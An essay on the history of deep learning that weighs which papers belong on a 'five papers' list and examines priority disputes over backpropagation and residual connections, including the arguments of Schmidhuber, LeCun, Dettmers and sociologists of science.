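In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat the 2016 version 100–0. Switching to a residual network raised the program's rating by more than 600 points, enough to win about 97% of games against the version without one. Sutton uses Go as one of his main examples because search and self-play can both use almost unlimited compute.

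WildML left AlphaGo out of its main entries because few people could reproduce it. A better reason to leave it off a list meant to explain chatbots is that its search did not carry over easily to text. DeepSeek tried a similar search while developing R1 and could not get it to work well at scale. But R1, like AlphaGo, learned from its own attempts, which were scored by whether they succeeded.

Both cases suggest that people chose the five papers by working backwards from chatbots. A list made with another application in mind would still include backpropagation, Adam, residual connections and attention, because they are useful in many areas, but GPT-3 would be the first dropped.

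### What a list for 2026 most needs

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is the most serious omission from a list meant to explain 2026 systems. The five works describe how to build a model like GPT-3, but they don't explain why a current model follows a plain request or works through a long problem before answering. InstructGPT is the natural choice to represent this training because it came first and covers ordinary requests, though DeepSeek-R1 better explains how models learned to reason.

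Parallel chips have the second-strongest claim. They are at least as necessary as anything on the list, but they explain why training on this scale is possible more than how the models work. AlexNet and ImageNet belong on a list explaining why so many researchers and companies turned to neural networks, but they matter less for understanding a current language model.

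## Why do historians, inventors and practitioners disagree?

People who argue about the five papers mostly agree on the dates. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Geoffrey Hinton, for example, both say that other people had published backpropagation before 1986. They disagree about whether credit should go to whoever published an idea first, got others to adopt it, showed that it works on a large problem, or produced the version people still use. Some historians and sociologists of AI doubt that single papers, however they are chosen, explain much about how the field changed.

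### Four standards, two inventions

The table applies the four standards to backpropagation and residual connections.

| Standard | Backpropagation | Residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| First to publish | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Hochreiter, 1991, for recurrent networks; Srivastava and colleagues, May 2015, for many different layers |
| Made others adopt it | Rumelhart and colleagues, 1986 | He and colleagues, December 2015 |
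| Showed that it worked at scale | Bell Labs' digit readers, 1990s, or AlexNet, 2012 | He and colleagues |
| Version still in use | Closest to Linnainmaa's | Closest to He and colleagues' |

The 1986 letter comes first by only one standard. Its networks were tiny. In the same year Terrence Sejnowski trained NETtalk, which read English text aloud and had 18,629 weights, according to Yuxi Liu's online history of backpropagation. Ten years later, NCR built Bell Labs' digit-reading networks into its cheque-reading machines. Any of the three could count as showing that backpropagation works at scale, depending on how large a problem has to be. The version now in use, in packages such as PyTorch, differentiates almost any chain of smooth operations, as Linnainmaa's method did, while the letter deals only with networks of simple units.

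Kaiming He and colleagues come first on three of the four standards for residual connections, so there is less to argue about. Schmidhuber could still dispute who comes first on scale. He says Highway Networks perform roughly as well as ResNets on ImageNet, citing a paper his group published in 2016. But the ResNet paper had reported its ImageNet results a year earlier.

Judging by scale also favours whoever has the best hardware. As akmaier points out, many experiments that now look routine were practically out of reach in 1991.

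### Credit by date

Schmidhuber wants credit for an invention to follow the date of publication. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he called himself "obsessed with proper credit assignment", and he revised the paper's timeline online as experts suggested improvements. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015), a response to the review article "Deep learning" by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, he wrote that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it, "but not for inventing it". He wanted machine learning to adopt the honour code of mathematics, which requires anyone who proves a new theorem with a technique similar to someone else's to make that clear.

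Under this rule, Hinton and He and colleagues still get plenty of credit, but Schmidhuber's objections to prizes go further. According to Analytics India Magazine, he complained in 2015 that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio "heavily cite each other" and fail to credit the field's pioneers. In 2020 and 2022, he published critiques of their 2018 Turing Award. In a mailing-list post, *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), he called the physics prize for Hinton and John Hopfield "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He wrote that the two men had republished methods that Alexey Ivakhnenko in Ukraine and Shun-Ichi Amari in Japan developed in the 1960s and 1970s, without crediting them even in later surveys.

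Schmidhuber's complaint is relevant because the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the prize for "discoveries and inventions", not influence. Dates can show whose work came first, but they can't prove plagiarism, which requires copying a source or knowingly omitting it. Schmidhuber allows that the first omissions may have been unintentional. His charge therefore depends on what Hinton and Hopfield knew when they wrote the later surveys, and on whether the earlier methods were really the same.

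Any rule based on dates is weakest when deciding whether two methods are the same. Schmidhuber told Analytics India Magazine that his early fast weight networks were equivalent to Transformers with linear attention, "apart from normalization". The softmax does that normalization in the 2017 Transformer, so the date settles the question only for someone who considers normalization a minor detail.

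It is also hard to know when to stop looking for earlier versions. Olazaran quotes the engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who wrote in 1991 that the earliest form of backpropagation "has probably not yet been found". Liu finds residual connections in a diagram in Frank Rosenblatt's 1962 book on perceptrons, 29 years before Hochreiter's thesis. If that diagram counts, Schmidhuber's group loses priority by its own standard. Rosenblatt trained his networks without gradients, so he can't have added the connections to stop gradients from vanishing. Excluding the diagram for this reason means judging an idea by its purpose as well as its date.

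### Credit for what came of an idea

LeCun told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber thinks a person with "the germ of an idea" should get credit for everything that comes after it. "That's not how things work," he said. Schmidhuber replied that science settles priority disputes with facts such as the dates on publications and patents, however many people take the other side. He also pointed out that Einstein did not build GPS, which is based on Einstein's ideas.

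LeCun's description doesn't match the rule Schmidhuber wrote down, which separates inventing from popularising. Some of the earlier work was much more than the germ of an idea. Linnainmaa's thesis included three pages of Fortran code, and Srivastava and colleagues trained networks of 100 layers before ResNet appeared. LeCun's objection is fairer when applied to the fast weight networks of 1991, which had only been tried on tiny problems.

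The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with Schmidhuber on the general principle, though he was defending Paul Werbos. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, he wrote that "good marketing does not imply priority", just as Newton's discoveries were still Newton's after Voltaire promoted them in continental Europe.

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers makes the most detailed case for crediting more than the idea. As a master's student in Lugano, he wrote a history of deep learning for Nvidia's blog that gave credit for impact. His adviser, who believed that only the first publication mattered, scolded him in class, and Dettmers felt forced to change the post. He later defended his view with thought experiments, including one about a person who has thought of every idea in deep learning but can't speak, write or program. Dettmers gives this person no credit, because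 nobody could know that any was due.

Dettmers then adds a second person who can explain the ideas to the world and a third who can make them work. He gives each of the three a third of the credit, since none can achieve anything without the others. If 1,000 people explain the ideas equally well and another 1,000 implement them, each of these people gets 1/3,000 of the credit, while the one person with the ideas keeps a third.

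Dettmers is discussing credit for an idea's impact, which he separates from credit for inventing it. He imagines a genius who writes down every possible idea, locks the notes away and dies. Humanity rediscovers every idea before finding the notes. Dettmers agrees that the genius invented everything, but says her impact was almost zero. So he and Schmidhuber are mostly answering different questions.

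His equal shares are harder to defend, because they don't depend on whether someone else could have done the same job. A reader of his post suggested using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each person adds to a project over every order in which people could join. With one inventor and one communicator, each gets half. If two people independently invent the same method and the project needs only one of them, the three people can join in six orders. In four of these, the project becomes possible when the communicator joins, and in the other two when one of the inventors does. The communicator gets two thirds and each inventor one sixth, whereas equal shares for ideas and communication would give each inventor a quarter. If there were five inventors, they would get only a sixth between them.

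Liu distinguishes priority, having an idea first, from paternity, being the source of later work. In his view, Linnainmaa has priority but no paternity, Rumelhart has paternity but no priority, and Werbos has both. He says credit usually goes to "the last re-inventor" because once a paper on a method is popular enough, nobody needs to invent the method again.

This distinction usefully directs attention to evidence of who learned from whom, but that evidence doesn't support Liu's own verdict on Werbos. By Liu's account, Rumelhart reached backpropagation in 1982 by extending an older rule for single-layer networks, and Rumelhart denied knowing of Werbos's work. Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, recalled that Werbos gave him a copy of his thesis in 1975 and that it soon disappeared under other papers on his desk. Griewank also reinvented the method, a year after the letter.

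### Multiple discovery, fame and names

The history of backpropagation fits a pattern that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1961. He argued that several people usually make the same scientific discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. He also claimed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that appear to have been made once. This stronger claim is hard to test, because a discovery with a single known discoverer doesn't count against it.

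Backpropagation had at least half a dozen inventors, which is evidence against the special importance of both the 1986 letter from Rumelhart's group and any one earlier inventor. David Parker and LeCun already had similar methods, so neural network researchers would probably have had backpropagation soon even if Rumelhart's group had never worked on it.

Merton described another pattern in 1968, the tendency for well-known scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. Similar advantages can affect who gets funding. Werbos told Olazaran that around 1981 he asked Charles Smith, a mathematician at MIT, to support a project applying his method to neural networks. Smith agreed that the idea was workable but told him, "you are not the right person, you are a civil servant". According to Werbos, Smith then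 moved to a foundation and helped finance the research group that included Rumelhart. This is only Werbos's account, and he had reason to feel bitter.

Good results persuaded some researchers whom Rumelhart's reputation had not, so fame doesn't fully explain how backpropagation spread. Rumelhart was already a respected psychologist when he described the method to Hinton in 1982, but Hinton told him why it wouldn't work. When Hinton returned to it a few years later, he asked his research group for a volunteer to program it. Everyone refused, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend. Sejnowski was quicker to adopt it, after finding that it trained about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine.

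In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this Stigler's law of eponymy but credited the idea to Merton, so the law is an example of what it describes. One of Dettmers's readers gave another example. Researchers named a standard optimization theorem after Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, who published it in 1951. Researchers later realised that William Karush had included it in his 1939 master's thesis, and many now call it the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker theorem. The correction shows that campaigns like Schmidhuber's can succeed, even for a student whose thesis few people read.

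Stigler's law applies only loosely to the five works, since none is named after a person, but the word "backpropagation" has a similar history. Rosenblatt used a version of the term in 1962 for a rough procedure that passed error signals back through a network without calculating derivatives.

### Histories without milestones

Olazaran, whose thesis is a history of neural networks up to 1991, rejects the idea of discovery altogether because he thinks the word wrongly suggests a single act at one time and place. He interviewed leading researchers on both sides of the argument over neural networks and found that scientists could interpret the same results differently for years. A controversy ends when one side wins enough allies, funding and followers that the other can no longer compete. He therefore considers it pointless to search control theory for anything resembling backpropagation, unless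 someone used that earlier work to develop a neural network method. Schmidhuber's timelines include many such resemblances.

The best example of such a controversy is the reception of Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. In what Olazaran calls the official history, the book proved that neural networks had no future and researchers had to abandon them. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran argues that this version took hold because it gave legitimacy to symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules, then becoming established. Triple Ampersand (2020) explains that Olazaran contrasts the official history with a "research-area" account, in which researchers had much more freedom to interpret the results. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

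Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) used citations to study the rivalry. For *Neurons spike back*, they collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI to compare the two groups' influence over time. They also took 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and mapped which of the 100 most-cited authors tend to be cited together. A community-detection algorithm divided these authors into two separate clusters. Cardon and his colleagues attribute the revival of neural networks to abundant data and computing power, which allowed researchers to return to the learning machines of early cybernetics.

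The two clusters suggest one reason early inventors went uncredited. Researchers who mostly cite their own community are unlikely to notice a control engineer or a specialist in rounding errors. However, Cardon and colleagues decided in advance to compare two groups, and they chose search terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning" for one and "expert system" and "Lisp" for the other. Neither set includes the main statistical methods that competed with both approaches.

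In *Between the Booms*, a column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how IBM developed speech recognition in the 1970s that used the probability of one word following another to work out what a speaker had said. To train it, IBM used 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably recognise words from a vocabulary of 5,000, though it needed a night to process each sentence. Learning word probabilities from a large body of text is thus decades older than GPT-3 and did not begin with neural networks.

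Haigh includes milestone papers, among them the 1986 letter and AlexNet, but he gives at least as much weight to institutions. Work on neural networks revived mostly outside the leading AI departments, among people trained in psychology and engineering. After funding for AI collapsed in the late 1980s, these researchers tended to call their work machine learning, which is partly why historians of AI lost track of them. Haigh's column also credits LeCun with inventing convolutional networks, which is the kind of attribution Schmidhuber keeps complaining about. Schmidhuber traces their basic design to a 1979 paper by Kunihiko Fukushima.

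Drawing on interviews and computational analysis, Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the dominance of deep learning to a new idea of scientific progress that emerged in the late 1980s, when the field began to rely on benchmarks to judge research. According to the summary of their argument in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), several rival methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014, partly because benchmarks favour methods whose accuracy improves reliably with scale. If only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

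Benchmarks also changed how researchers kept track of who had done what. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews with people who work on language technology. Senior academics remembered a small community in which everybody knew each other and judged a new program by whether any machine had done the same thing before. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the field grew so large that, in one participant's words, "nobody owned the first evers anymore". A benchmark score lets strangers see how well a method works, but it doesn't record where the idea came from.

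These accounts explain why the field rewarded accuracy, but not why a deep residual network made fewer errors than an equally deep plain one. Olazaran argues that a method's technical superiority can't explain its victory, because researchers decide which method is superior through the controversy itself. This argument fits the 1960s, when researchers had few shared tests, better than it fits ResNet. By 2015 computer-vision researchers had agreed to judge networks by their errors on ImageNet. That agreement was social, but it let them determine by experiment which network was better.

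### A list for learning

Most people who recommend the five papers want newcomers to know what a working system contains, and for that it matters little who had each idea first. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a survey of the field's building blocks, uses ResNet to explain residual connections and briefly mentions that LSTMs and Highway Networks had already used similar paths. Students therefore learn the simplest version, which is also the one in use, and find out where to look for its origins. For most of them, Linnainmaa's thesis would be a poor introduction to backpropagation because it is in Finnish.

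Such lists can still mislead people about the past. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whom Olazaran quotes, observed that scientists learn mainly from textbooks, and that each major change in a field leads to new textbooks that make its history look like steady progress towards the present. A list of five papers in date order can have the same effect, wrongly suggesting that each paper built on the one before. ResNet, for example, came after Adam but did not use it.

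Teaching also can't be the only purpose of a list of original papers. A beginner would learn backpropagation, Adam, residual connections and attention more quickly from Karpathy's 200-line program than from the papers that introduced or popularised them. People who recommend the originals usually want to honour the authors as well, which gives overlooked inventors a fair reason to object. A sentence or two about earlier work, like those in the computer-vision survey, would answer much of that objection without adding papers to the list.
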